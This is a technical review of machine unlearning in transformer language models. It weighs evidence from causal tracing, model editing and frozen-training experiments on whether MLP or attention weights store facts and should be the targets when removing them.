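# MLP and Attention Weights as Targets of Language Model Unlearning

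## The parts of a transformer block and what unlearning changes

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. For large language models, the data to be removed is usually private details, copyrighted books or hazardous technical knowledge. The clean solution would be to retrain from the start without the offending documents, but *WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) rules this out for large models because of the cost and the difficulty of tracing which documents to leave out. Researchers therefore mostly fine-tune the finished model instead, training it a little further on an objective that makes the unwanted answers less likely.

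Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, most of the weights are in the attention layers and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layers. A common account of how these models recall facts is that MLP layers store the facts and attention layers carry them to the position where the model produces its answer. If this is right, the effect of an unlearning method should depend a good deal on which kind of layer it alters.

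### A factual prompt inside a block

Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, work with prompts such as "What is Federica Azure's Social Security Number?", where the person is invented and the correct answer begins with 900. They divide each prompt into question words, a subject (Federica Azure) and a relation (Social Security Number), and call the answer the attribute. The model has to produce the attribute from the subject and relation.

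It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In OLMo-7B, an open model that appears in many unlearning experiments, that vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 blocks. The smaller OLMo-1B has 2,048 entries and 16 blocks, according to *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025). Each block contains one attention layer followed by one MLP, and neither of them replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on:

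$$x'_t = x_t + A_t, \qquad x''_t = x'_t + M(x'_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector at token position $t$ when it enters the block, $A_t$ is what the attention layer adds and $M(x'_t)$ is what the MLP adds. The vector that these layers add to at each position is called the residual stream. After the last block, an output matrix (the unembedding matrix) turns the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. If the model answers correctly, "900" gets the highest probability.

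The equations leave out the normalisation steps between modules, which seems a safe simplification for studying unlearning. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, compared the normalisation parameters and the unembedding matrix before and after unlearning and found cosine similarities above 0.999, so these parts had barely changed. However, they could not rule out that even this small change had some effect.

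**The attention layer** is the only part of a block that moves information from one position to another. It consists of several heads working in parallel (32 in OLMo-7B, 16 in OLMo-1B). Each head has its own share of four trained matrices, the query, key, value and output matrices, or Q, K, V and O. To update position $t$, a head computes a query from the vector at $t$, and a key and a value from the vector at every position $s$ up to and including $t$:

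$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_s = W_K x_s, \qquad v_s = W_V x_s$$

It then compares the query with each key and passes the results through a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The number $a_{ts}$ is the share that position $s$ gets in what the head brings to position $t$. The output of the whole layer is the sum over heads $h$:

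$$A_t = \sum_h W_O^{h} \sum_{s \le t} a^{h}_{ts}\, W_V^{h} x_s$$

So Q and K settle where a head reads from, and V and O settle what it carries over.

Many papers call the scores $a_{ts}$ "attention weights". This can be confusing, because the model computes those scores afresh for each prompt and training never edits them directly. "Attention pattern" is a better name for the scores, and it leaves "attention weights" for the matrices Q, K, V and O.

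In the Azure prompt, the vector at the final position starts out representing only the token that ends the question. For the model to give the right person's number, that vector must come to depend on the name several tokens earlier. Only attention can create this dependence, because no other part of the architecture moves information between positions. This is true wherever in the network the number is stored.

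**The MLP** works on each position separately. In the LLaMA family and most recent models it has three matrices. The up projection and the gate projection both map the residual stream to a longer list of numbers, one per neuron. A non-linear function $f$ acts on the gate's output, and the MLP multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The down projection maps the result back to the width of the stream:

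$$m(x) = f(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\, x), \qquad M(x) = W_{\text{down}}\, m(x) = \sum_{i} m_i(x)\, w_i$$

Older models such as GPT-2 have no gate, so $m(x) = f(W_{\text{up}}\, x)$. In both designs, $m_i(x)$ is the coefficient of neuron $i$, and $w_i$, column $i$ of the down projection, is that neuron's MLP value vector. Each neuron therefore always adds the same vector to the stream, scaled by an amount that depends on the prompt. Hong and colleagues treat LLaMA's up and gate projections together as the part that computes coefficients. This matches the view of MLPs as key-value memories, in which the coefficients respond to a pattern in the input and the value vectors hold the associated content.

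"Value" means different things in the attention and MLP modules, and Hong and colleagues add to the confusion by writing $W_V$ for the MLP's down projection. The attention matrix V multiplies its input vector, so its output varies with the prompt, whereas an MLP value vector is itself a set of trained weights that stay fixed until someone edits them.

Coefficients and attention patterns depend both on a module's own weights and on the vectors that reach it from earlier blocks. If an unlearning run alters only block 3, the residual stream entering block 20 also changes, so block 20 computes different coefficients and a different attention pattern even though its own weights are unchanged. A changed activation in a module is thus weak evidence that unlearning edited that module.

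### Unlearning as an optimisation problem

The usual definition, which Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, adopt for their software library of unlearning methods and tests, has two parts. The method should erase the influence of a forget set, and it should preserve the model's utility, meaning its performance on everything else. A retain set, separate from the forget set, helps with the second part. Jia and colleagues write the whole as a single problem over the weights $\theta$:

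$$\min_\theta \;\; \ell_f(D_f; \theta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(D_r; \theta)$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ on the forget set $D_f$ decreases as the model forgets. The retain loss $\ell_r$ on the retain set $D_r$ is normally the ordinary training loss, and $\lambda$ sets its importance. When $\lambda = 0$, the retain set is not used, and earlier work cited by Jia and colleagues found that utility falls sharply. Methods differ mainly in their forget loss.

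The simplest choice runs training backwards. Let $L(D;\theta)$ be the ordinary loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct answer tokens. **Gradient ascent** raises this loss on the forget set, which amounts to minimising

$$\ell_{\text{GA}} = -L(D_f; \theta)$$

This loss has no lower bound. After the model has stopped giving the answer, training can still reduce the loss by making the answer even less probable, and the updates keep damaging whatever else depends on the same weights.

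**Gradient difference** adds the retain set, so that each step pushes the loss up on one set and down on the other:

$$\ell_{\text{GD}} = -L(D_f; \theta) + \lambda\, L(D_r; \theta)$$

Versions under this name can differ in the second term. Hong and colleagues describe one that keeps the model's output distribution on reference text close to the original model's.

**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** repairs the missing floor. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) starts from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one not, and drops the preferred response. What is left is a loss on the forget answers alone, which *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives as

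$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f} \log\!\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the model before unlearning, so $r$ starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the model forgets. The loss cannot drop below zero. Differentiating it shows that each example's update is the gradient ascent update multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which is 1 at the start. Once an answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, this factor is about 0.03 with $\beta = 0.9$, so the example contributes little to the update. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor would still be about 0.77, and as $\beta$ goes to zero NPO becomes gradient ascent.

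**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** ignores the output probabilities and works on the residual stream partway up the network. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pick a layer $\ell$ and a random unit vector $u$, which they keep fixed throughout training. Writing $h(t)$ for the model's hidden state at layer $\ell$ on token $t$, and $h_{\text{orig}}(t)$ for that of the original model, they minimise

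$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right] + \alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\!\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t} \lVert h(t) - h_{\text{orig}}(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the lengths of the texts in tokens, $c$ is a scale and $\alpha$ a weight. On hazardous text the loss drives every hidden state towards one large, meaningless vector, and on harmless text it holds the states where they were. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) spells out the consequence. If all forget-set tokens did reach that vector, the later layers would receive the same input whichever fact the prompt concerned, and the model would have to answer every such prompt alike.

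Li and colleagues found that they could compute this loss at layer $\ell$ and update only layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$. Because RMU changes only these three layers, they inferred that it may obscure the knowledge more than it removes it.

### Three benchmarks

Most experiments on module choice use one of three tests. The tests differ in where the knowledge came from, which may affect where the model stores it.

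In *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 question-answer pairs. They fine-tuned models on all the profiles, then applied unlearning methods to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10% of the data). Because the authors do not exist, a model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning. This also makes it practical to fine-tune a second model on the retained authors only and check whether the unlearned model behaves like it. For each model, they compare the probability of a paraphrased correct answer (a certain author writes historical fiction) with that of altered answers (she writes romance), then run a statistical test on the two sets of ratios. None of their four baseline methods, which include gradient ascent and gradient difference, passed that test on the 1% split. On the larger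 splits, the runs that scored well on forgetting had become unusable, and some produced gibberish.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that serves as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* had 3,668 questions, and a later revision has 4,157. A successful unlearning method lowers accuracy towards 25%, the level of guessing, without lowering scores on a general knowledge test such as MMLU. Li and colleagues used RMU to lower Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Its overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its accuracy on MMLU's virology and computer security questions dropped a great deal.

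SemEval-2025 Task 4 was a public competition. The organisers fine-tuned OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B to memorise synthetic creative documents, synthetic personal records and real documents, and entrants had to remove part of this material. Agrawal and Huang describe the score as the mean of three numbers: a harmonic mean of how well the model forgot and retained, its resistance to membership inference (an attack that guesses whether a text was in the training data), and its MMLU accuracy. The organisers report in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) that most systems struggled to forget completely while keeping utility.

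The combined score can reward a badly damaged model. The organisers' gradient ascent baseline on the 7B model scored 0 on the first component and 0.269 on MMLU, which is close to guessing and down from about 0.51 for the original model. Yet its final score was 0.394, above the NPO baseline's 0.188, because a membership attack can extract almost no information from a model that damaged, which gave it 0.912 on that component. Any comparison of module types on this benchmark should therefore examine the components separately.

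Dorna and colleagues sort benchmarks by how the model acquired the knowledge. For TOFU and the SemEval task, researchers first fine-tune the model on the facts. WMDP tests knowledge that an off-the-shelf model learned in pretraining. A short fine-tuning run may well store facts in different weights than months of pretraining would, so a finding about MLPs on TOFU does not necessarily hold for WMDP.

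### Module type, layer, and two questions

In this literature, "layer" can mean a module, as in "attention layer", or a depth, as in "layer 5", which is the whole sixth block because the count starts at zero. A researcher who restricts unlearning has to choose both which depths and which module types to update. RMU restricts depth when it limits updates to three consecutive layers, whereas updating the MLPs of all 32 blocks and freezing all attention would restrict module type.

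Agrawal and Huang varied depth and module type separately in their experiments on OLMo-7B. In separate runs, they trained the whole model, both module types in layers 0 to 5, only the attention in those layers, and only the MLPs in those layers. Comparing the first two runs measures the effect of depth, and comparing the last two measures the effect of module type at the same depth. Studies that change depth and module type together cannot show which one produced the result.

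None of the four losses has a term that depends on module type. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO work on the output probabilities, which depend on the weights of every block. RMU's loss depends only on the weights up to layer $\ell$, so later blocks receive no gradient from it. In the blocks that a loss does reach, both MLP and attention matrices receive gradients unless a researcher freezes some of them. Training could make "900" improbable after the Azure prompt in several ways. It could rewrite the MLP value vectors that contribute the number, or change the up and gate projections so that the relevant coefficients stay near zero. It could also change Q and K so that the final position no longer reads from the name, or V and O so that attention brings different information to that position. A person typing the question would see the same failure to answer in every case. If MLP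 value vectors hold the fact, however, only the first of these changes would alter the fact itself, and the others would leave it in the model for a later user to recover.

Two experimental questions remain. The first is how the updates of an unlearning run divide between MLP weights and attention weights when nothing is frozen. The second is whether the model still forgets, and how much utility it loses, when a researcher freezes one module type and trains only the other.

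## The case for targeting MLP weights: they store the facts

In its strongest form, the common account of factual recall holds that MLP layers store facts and attention layers only move them. If a method can remove a fact only by changing the weights that hold it, then unlearning should change MLP weights and can leave attention weights alone.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. Most of the evidence for them comes from interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, and from model editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model. The evidence that MLPs store facts is fairly good. The evidence that attention only moves them is weaker, and few of these experiments test whether removing a fact requires changing the place where it is stored.

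### MLPs as key-value memories

The idea that MLPs store things began with Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, they noticed that the MLP equation is almost identical to that of a neural memory, an older network component that holds a list of key-value pairs. A neural memory compares its input with every key and returns a mixture of the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. In a GPT-2-style MLP, a neuron's row of the up projection acts as the key and its MLP value vector acts as the value. The one difference is that a neural memory applies a softmax to the matches, while an MLP applies a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

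A toy example shows how this works. Suppose that the residual stream has only three entries and that the unembedding matrix reads them directly as scores for the tokens "900", "412" and "unknown". The vector $x = (1, 0, 2)$ reaches an MLP with three neurons:

| Neuron | Key | Match with $x$ | Coefficient after ReLU | MLP value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 | (2, 0, 0) | (6, 0, 0) |
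| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The MLP adds the contributions, (6, 1, 1), to the stream, which becomes (7, 1, 3). Before the MLP, the model would have given "900" a probability of about 24% and ranked "unknown" highest. After it, the probability of "900" is about 98%. Neuron 3 would have raised the score of "412", but its key does not match this input.

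Now suppose that someone wants the model to forget "900". Setting neuron 1's value vector to zero leaves the stream at (1, 1, 3), and the probability of "900" falls to about 11%. Changing neuron 1's key to (1, 0, −1) instead makes the match −1 and the coefficient zero, which gives the same output. But the vector (2, 0, 0) is then still in the down projection, and a little training on the key would bring the answer back. An edit to an earlier attention layer could have a similar effect by changing $x$, leaving both the key and the value vector intact. This is the reasoning behind the premise about removal, but the example was built to have one storage site, so it isn't evidence that real models have one.

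Geva, Schuster and colleagues tested the analogy on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 10 keys from each layer and retrieved, for each key, the 25 pieces of training text that gave the highest coefficient. Graduate students found at least one pattern in the texts for every key, and the patterns covered 65 to 80% of the texts. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. The researchers also multiplied each value vector by the unembedding matrix to see which token scored highest. In layers 1 to 10, this token almost never matched the word that followed the key's strongest example. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

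These results support the claim that MLPs hold associations between input patterns and likely next words. But a pattern such as ending in "substitutes" isn't a fact, so the claim that MLPs store facts needs other evidence. A layer also combines many memories to make a prediction. A typical input activated between 10 and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it. In a real model, the "900" is probably spread over many value vectors, so an edit that found only one of them might do little. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents key-value retrieval as one interpretation of the MLP.

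### Causal tracing and the severing test

The best-known evidence about facts themselves comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Its method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose answer is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every internal activation.
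2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first block, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token position, and let the rest of the computation continue.

If $o$ is the correct answer, $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run and $\mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean}\,h}[o]$ its probability after restoring state $h$, the indirect effect of $h$ is

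$$\text{IE}(h) = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean}\,h}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) completed correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single residual stream state could recover much of this loss at the last token of the prompt in late layers, as expected, since the model is about to answer there. The same was true at the last token of the subject in middle layers, where restoring the layer 15 state recovered 8.7 percentage points on average.

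Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of the MLPs and of the attention layers separately, ten consecutive layers at a time. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect, so the relevant information seems to build up across layers. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention outputs recovered more than MLP outputs. Restoring attention outputs centred on layer 32 brought the answer's probability back to 16.5%, slightly more than the MLPs achieved at the subject (15.0%). Tracing alone therefore doesn't show that attention is less important than MLPs. Because the two modules matter at different positions, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall properties of the subject and that later attention copies them to the end of the prompt.

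**The severing test** shows how a restored state affects the answer. When the researchers restore a clean state at layer 10 of the last subject token, for example, every later module at that token receives better input and may help to recover the answer. To isolate the MLPs, they hold the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, so the state can act only through paths that bypass those MLPs. If it still restores the answer, its effect doesn't depend on them. Meng and colleagues found that states in the lowest layers lost their effect without the later MLPs, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Severing the attention modules in the same way produced no such difference between layers. The MLPs in the middle layers must therefore change the subject's representation in a way that the answer depends on.

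Results are similar in some other models. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), by largely the same team, reports a large gap after severing the MLPs and no shift of the curve after severing attention. In *Circuit-Diff* (2026), the gap between severing the two module types on Gemma-2-2B is largest in layers 3 to 10. But Meng and colleagues saw stronger effects from the first attention layers at the subject in GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX. They considered that attention parameters might store more in these models, or that models with fewer layers have to assemble the subject's name in just one or two layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports a larger difference. Its interventions pointed to early MLPs in GPT-based models, while Qwen-based models concentrated factual associations more in attention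 than in MLPs. The premise that MLPs store facts may therefore hold only for some families of models.

### From activations to weights

Causal tracing only alters activations. To test whether the MLP weights can hold a fact, Meng and colleagues built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the down projection $W$ of one middle layer as a memory and writes a new pair into it. The key $k_*$ is the vector of coefficients that the MLP computes at the last subject token, averaged over several contexts. For the value, ROME searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. The edit is then

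$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises the coefficient vectors that arise on ordinary Wikipedia text. Multiplying out gives $\hat W k_* = v_*$, so the layer now writes the new content whenever it meets this subject, and the factor $C^{-1}$ keeps the disturbance to other pairs as small as possible.

On 7,500 false facts, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one 100% of the time, and 96.4% of the time when the question was reworded. For related subjects whose facts should not have changed, the right answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strong effects.

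In a small experiment in the same study, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the attention weights Q, K and V in layer 33 of GPT-2 XL, where tracing had shown a strong attention effect, and kept each weight within 0.001 of its old value. Given the original prompt, the edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked what the Eiffel Tower is, it still described a symbol of France, whereas the ROME-edited model called it the symbol of Rome. This fits the view that attention governs how a model gets from a subject to a particular word, while the fact itself is stored elsewhere. Unlearning that changed only attention might therefore suppress the answers to the training questions but not to paraphrases of them.

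However, the attention edit differs from ROME in method and depth as well as module type, and its failure to generalise could come from any of these. ROME solves an equation for one carefully chosen vector, while the attention edit used ordinary training under a tight limit, at one layer and without the O matrix.

### Three steps of recall

Meng and colleagues left open how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked this out for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They stop one position from attending to another over a window of layers, a method called attention knockout, and measure how far the probability of the right answer falls. This tests where the necessary information travels, whereas tracing tests which states can restore an answer.

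They describe recall as three steps. Take their prompt "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

**Enrichment.** In the early and middle layers, the vector at the last subject token ("Music") comes to represent many things about the subject. The researchers measured this by taking the 50 tokens that the vector scores highest and calculating the share that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share approached 50% in the upper layers. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Setting the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero for ten early layers reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

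The last position first receives information about the relation from the words other than the subject ("is owned by"). Blocking this flow lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%.

In later layers, the last position extracts information from the subject, and blocking this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. For 68.2% of the queries in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's update to the last position had the final answer as its top token. The same was true of MLP layers for 31.3% of the queries.

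The enrichment result is good evidence that MLPs store facts, because related content appears at the subject and disappears when the MLPs' output is removed. When the researchers gave attention the subject's vectors from earlier layers, before enrichment, extraction fell by up to half, so attention depends on what the MLPs have added.

The extraction result fits less well with the claim that attention only moves facts. When attention read the subject, the answer ranked on average about 1,000th among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and attention brought it to first place. If attention only moved facts, the answer should already have been prominent. A rank of 1,000 is within the top 2%, so the answer does seem to be there in some form, but attention has to select it from many candidates. Some heads may also supply part of the association from their own parameters, which is where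 the opposing case starts.

### Training with part of the model frozen

The experiments so far examine trained models. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained small LLaMA-style transformers from scratch with parts frozen at their random starting values. If one type of module does most of the storing, a model in which it is frozen should memorise badly.

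Their memorisation task has 262,144 pairs, each linking a key to one of 512 numbers chosen at random. The model can't infer a random number from its key, so it has to store 9 bits per pair. They compared a standard model with three others. Frozen-MLP never updates its MLP matrices. Frozen-QK never updates Q and K, but still trains V. MixiT replaces the attention pattern with a fixed random matrix that doesn't depend on the input.

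| Model | Accuracy | Bits stored per trainable parameter | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 2.98 | 790,400 |
| Frozen-MLP | 19% | 1.13 | 394,880 |
| Frozen-QK | 69% | 2.25 | 724,352 |
| MixiT | 67% | 2.18 | 724,736 |

Freezing the MLPs hurt memorisation by far the most. Part of the reason is that it removes half of the trainable parameters, but each remaining parameter also stored about half as much as each one in Frozen-QK. The ranking was different on two tasks that require finding something earlier in the same input, where Frozen-MLP scored 99.89% and 100%, while MixiT scored 48.58% and 11.24%. So the MLPs did most of the memorising and attention retrieved information from the input, which largely fits the common account. If attention handles retrieval from context, leaving it untouched ought to protect that ability, which is the best argument that an MLP-only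 method should do little harm to utility.

The table also shows that attention matters. Freezing Q and K lowered accuracy by 31 points, although they make up about 8% of the standard model's trainable parameters. Dong and colleagues conclude that MLPs and attention work together to memorise, and that the MLPs contribute more. V was still trained in every variant with limited attention, so none of these runs confined storage to the MLPs. The models were also tiny by current standards and learned random pairs, and large models may learn facts from ordinary text differently.

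### Unlearning methods that build in the premise

In the older MLP design that Geva, Schuster and colleagues analysed, MLPs contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, so freezing attention leaves most of the model open to change. Methods based on the view that MLPs store facts usually target only certain MLP layers, matrices or neurons. Mechanistic Unlearning, for example, selects the MLPs where the model appears to look up facts.

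The clearest recent example is Consistency-Aware Editing, a method designed to remove everything a model knows about one entity, which Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*. They first repeated tracing and severing on 100 entities from RWKU, a benchmark that groups facts by entity. Disabling the MLPs reduced the causal effect substantially, and disabling attention reduced it much less. The paper describes the tracing result inconsistently. According to the main text, MLPs have greater influence especially in higher layers and at the final token. The figure caption instead has MLPs dominating at the last subject token and attention mattering at the end, which matches what Meng and colleagues found. Either way, Han and colleagues give the severing result as their reason to edit MLPs.

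The edit itself resembles ROME's, with many facts at once. From Wikidata they collect statements about the entity (that Jackie Chan was born in Hong Kong, that he starred in *Rush Hour*), paraphrase them, and record the MLP's coefficient vectors at the last subject token as the columns of a matrix $K_f$. A second matrix $K_r$ holds coefficient vectors for unrelated text. If $R$ is the change they want in the layer's output for the entity, the change to the down projection is

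$$\Delta = R K_f^\top \left(K_r K_r^\top + K_f K_f^\top\right)^{-1}$$

The first part pushes the outputs for the entity in the desired direction, and the inverse shrinks the change along directions that other text also uses. To find $R$, the method searches for an adjustment to the hidden state that makes the model express ignorance, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments for different prompts similar. Without this penalty, edits for separate facts can conflict, and some paraphrased prompts can still elicit the facts. The method changes only the down projection, so it rewrites MLP value vectors and leaves the keys and all attention weights unchanged.

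Han and colleagues edit MLP value vectors and report better forgetting on RWKU and TOFU than earlier unlearning and editing methods. Their results show that such edits can be effective, but one would have to run the same procedure on attention weights to learn whether the choice of module explains the improvement.

*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) also starts from the key-value account, but it trains attention weights as well as MLP weights. It scores MLP neurons by how strongly they affect the loss on the forget set, then trains the down-projection weights of the highest-scoring neurons together with all the attention projections. On TOFU with LLaMA2-7B, it kept 78% exact matches on retained questions, compared with 72.25% for the same kind of training without the neuron restriction. It also forgot less, leaving 20% exact matches on the forget set compared with 10.25%. Since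 the attention weights could change too, the better retention can't show that changing MLP weights alone is enough.

RMU is harder to classify by module type. Li and colleagues limited its updates to three layers, but a run could satisfy that limit by training every matrix in those layers or only the down projections. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as perturbing activations within a window of MLP layers, but where a loss perturbs activations doesn't determine which matrices the optimiser changes. The paper also describes RMU as updating a single layer, whereas Li and colleagues update three. An RMU result is therefore evidence about module type only if the experimenters state which matrices they trained.

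### Influence is not storage

The main objection to this evidence is that tracing locates influence, and a module can influence an answer without storing it. When Meng and colleagues restore an MLP's output, they put back everything the clean run had computed up to that point, including what earlier layers contributed.

Suppose that in the Azure prompt from the SemEval task, the early MLPs only identified the person named and wrote an internal label for her. The V and O matrices of a later attention head then turned this label into "900". Corrupting the name would destroy the answer, restoring the MLP outputs at the name would bring it back, and severing the MLPs would remove the effect. Meng and colleagues' tracing results would all look the same, even though the number was stored in attention weights. Unlearning applied to the MLPs would at best stop the model from reaching it.

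The enrichment experiments make an extreme version of this account unlikely for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, because words related to the subject can be read from its last token before attention extracts the answer. They don't rule out a mixed version, in which MLPs supply much of the content and attention heads complete it. The enrichment measure also counts any related word and relies on projecting middle-layer vectors onto the vocabulary, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation.

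Meng and colleagues knew that activations were not enough, so they also edited weights. ROME's success shows that a middle-layer MLP can hold a new fact, but not that it held the old one. After the edit, the model might still contain "Paris" in other weights, with "Rome" overriding it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues also point to work by Peter Hase and others, who changed facts by editing weights outside the locations that localisation methods had identified.

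An override may be good enough for model editing, where the user wants a new answer, but unlearning has to remove the old fact. If the MLP edit has only overridden that fact, the method will pass a test of the model's answers without removing it, because whatever weights held the fact still hold it.

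## The case for targeting attention weights: they retrieve facts and store some

A method that changes only MLPs will miss any facts that attention stores, so a fact that an MLP edit has only overridden may survive in the attention matrices. Even if MLPs store every fact, a model can use one only if attention brings it to the position where the model answers. Blocking that step might therefore be enough, and it might do less damage to the model's other abilities.

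### How an attention head can hold a fact

If a head only moved information, what it wrote at the final position would be roughly what it read at the subject. A head that stores a fact has to turn what it reads into something new. The product of the head's V and O matrices determines which of these happens, and one can always write that product as a sum of pairs, known as its singular value decomposition:

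$$W_O^h W_V^h = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i\, b_i^\top$$

The head compares the vector at the subject with each input direction $b_i$ and writes the output direction $u_i$ in proportion to the match, the strength $\sigma_i$ and the attention score. This resembles the key-value view of an MLP, with $b_i$ as the key and $u_i$ as the value vector. The main difference is that no non-linear function switches a pair of directions off when the match is poor. An attention head also has far fewer pairs than an MLP has neurons. In OLMo-7B, each head has at most 128 pairs because it gets 128 of the 4,096 entries.

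In this way, a head could turn an internal label for Federica Azure into "900" if one $b_i$ matched the label and the corresponding $u_i$ raised the score of "900". Causal tracing can't rule out this case.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues, who described the three steps of recall, reported that in trained models the attention heads that extract attributes often encode mappings from subjects to attributes in their own parameters. An answer such as "Apple" can therefore come from the enriched subject vector, from the head's weights, or from both. If both supply it, editing only the MLPs or only the head could fail because the other would still give the old answer.

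### Memorising without MLPs

Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, worked out how much an attention layer can store without any help. Their model has one attention layer and no MLP, and it has to learn arbitrary associations, each linking a sequence of tokens to the token that should follow. For $H$ heads of size $d_h$ and a residual stream of width $d$, they proved that some choice of weights memorises at least

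$$H d_h + d$$

associations, whatever the length of the sequences. For an attention layer the size of OLMo-7B's, the formula gives 8,192.

The proof also shows that O can store the associations while Q and K distinguish the sequences. Dana and colleagues first choose Q and K so that the layer mixes its input vectors differently for each sequence and no mixture is a linear combination of the others. They then solve a system of linear equations for an O that turns each mixture into a vector that yields the right next token. The system has a solution as long as the number of associations doesn't exceed the number given by the formula.

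Trained models memorized more associations than the formula guarantees. In one set of experiments, the model had to learn a next token for each of the 2,500 possible pairs from a 50-token vocabulary. With 20 heads of size 10 and a width of 10, the proof guarantees only 210 associations. In practice, accuracy rose linearly with the number of heads, though much faster than the bound, and with the square of the head size.

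These results concern the capacity of attention layers, and a large model that also has MLPs may not use its attention layers this way. MLPs may store facts more efficiently, since Dana and colleagues cite a proof that an MLP can memorise $n$ discrete labels with roughly $\sqrt{n}$ neurons. Dong and colleagues' frozen-MLP model memorised some pairs, but inefficiently, which is consistent with this.

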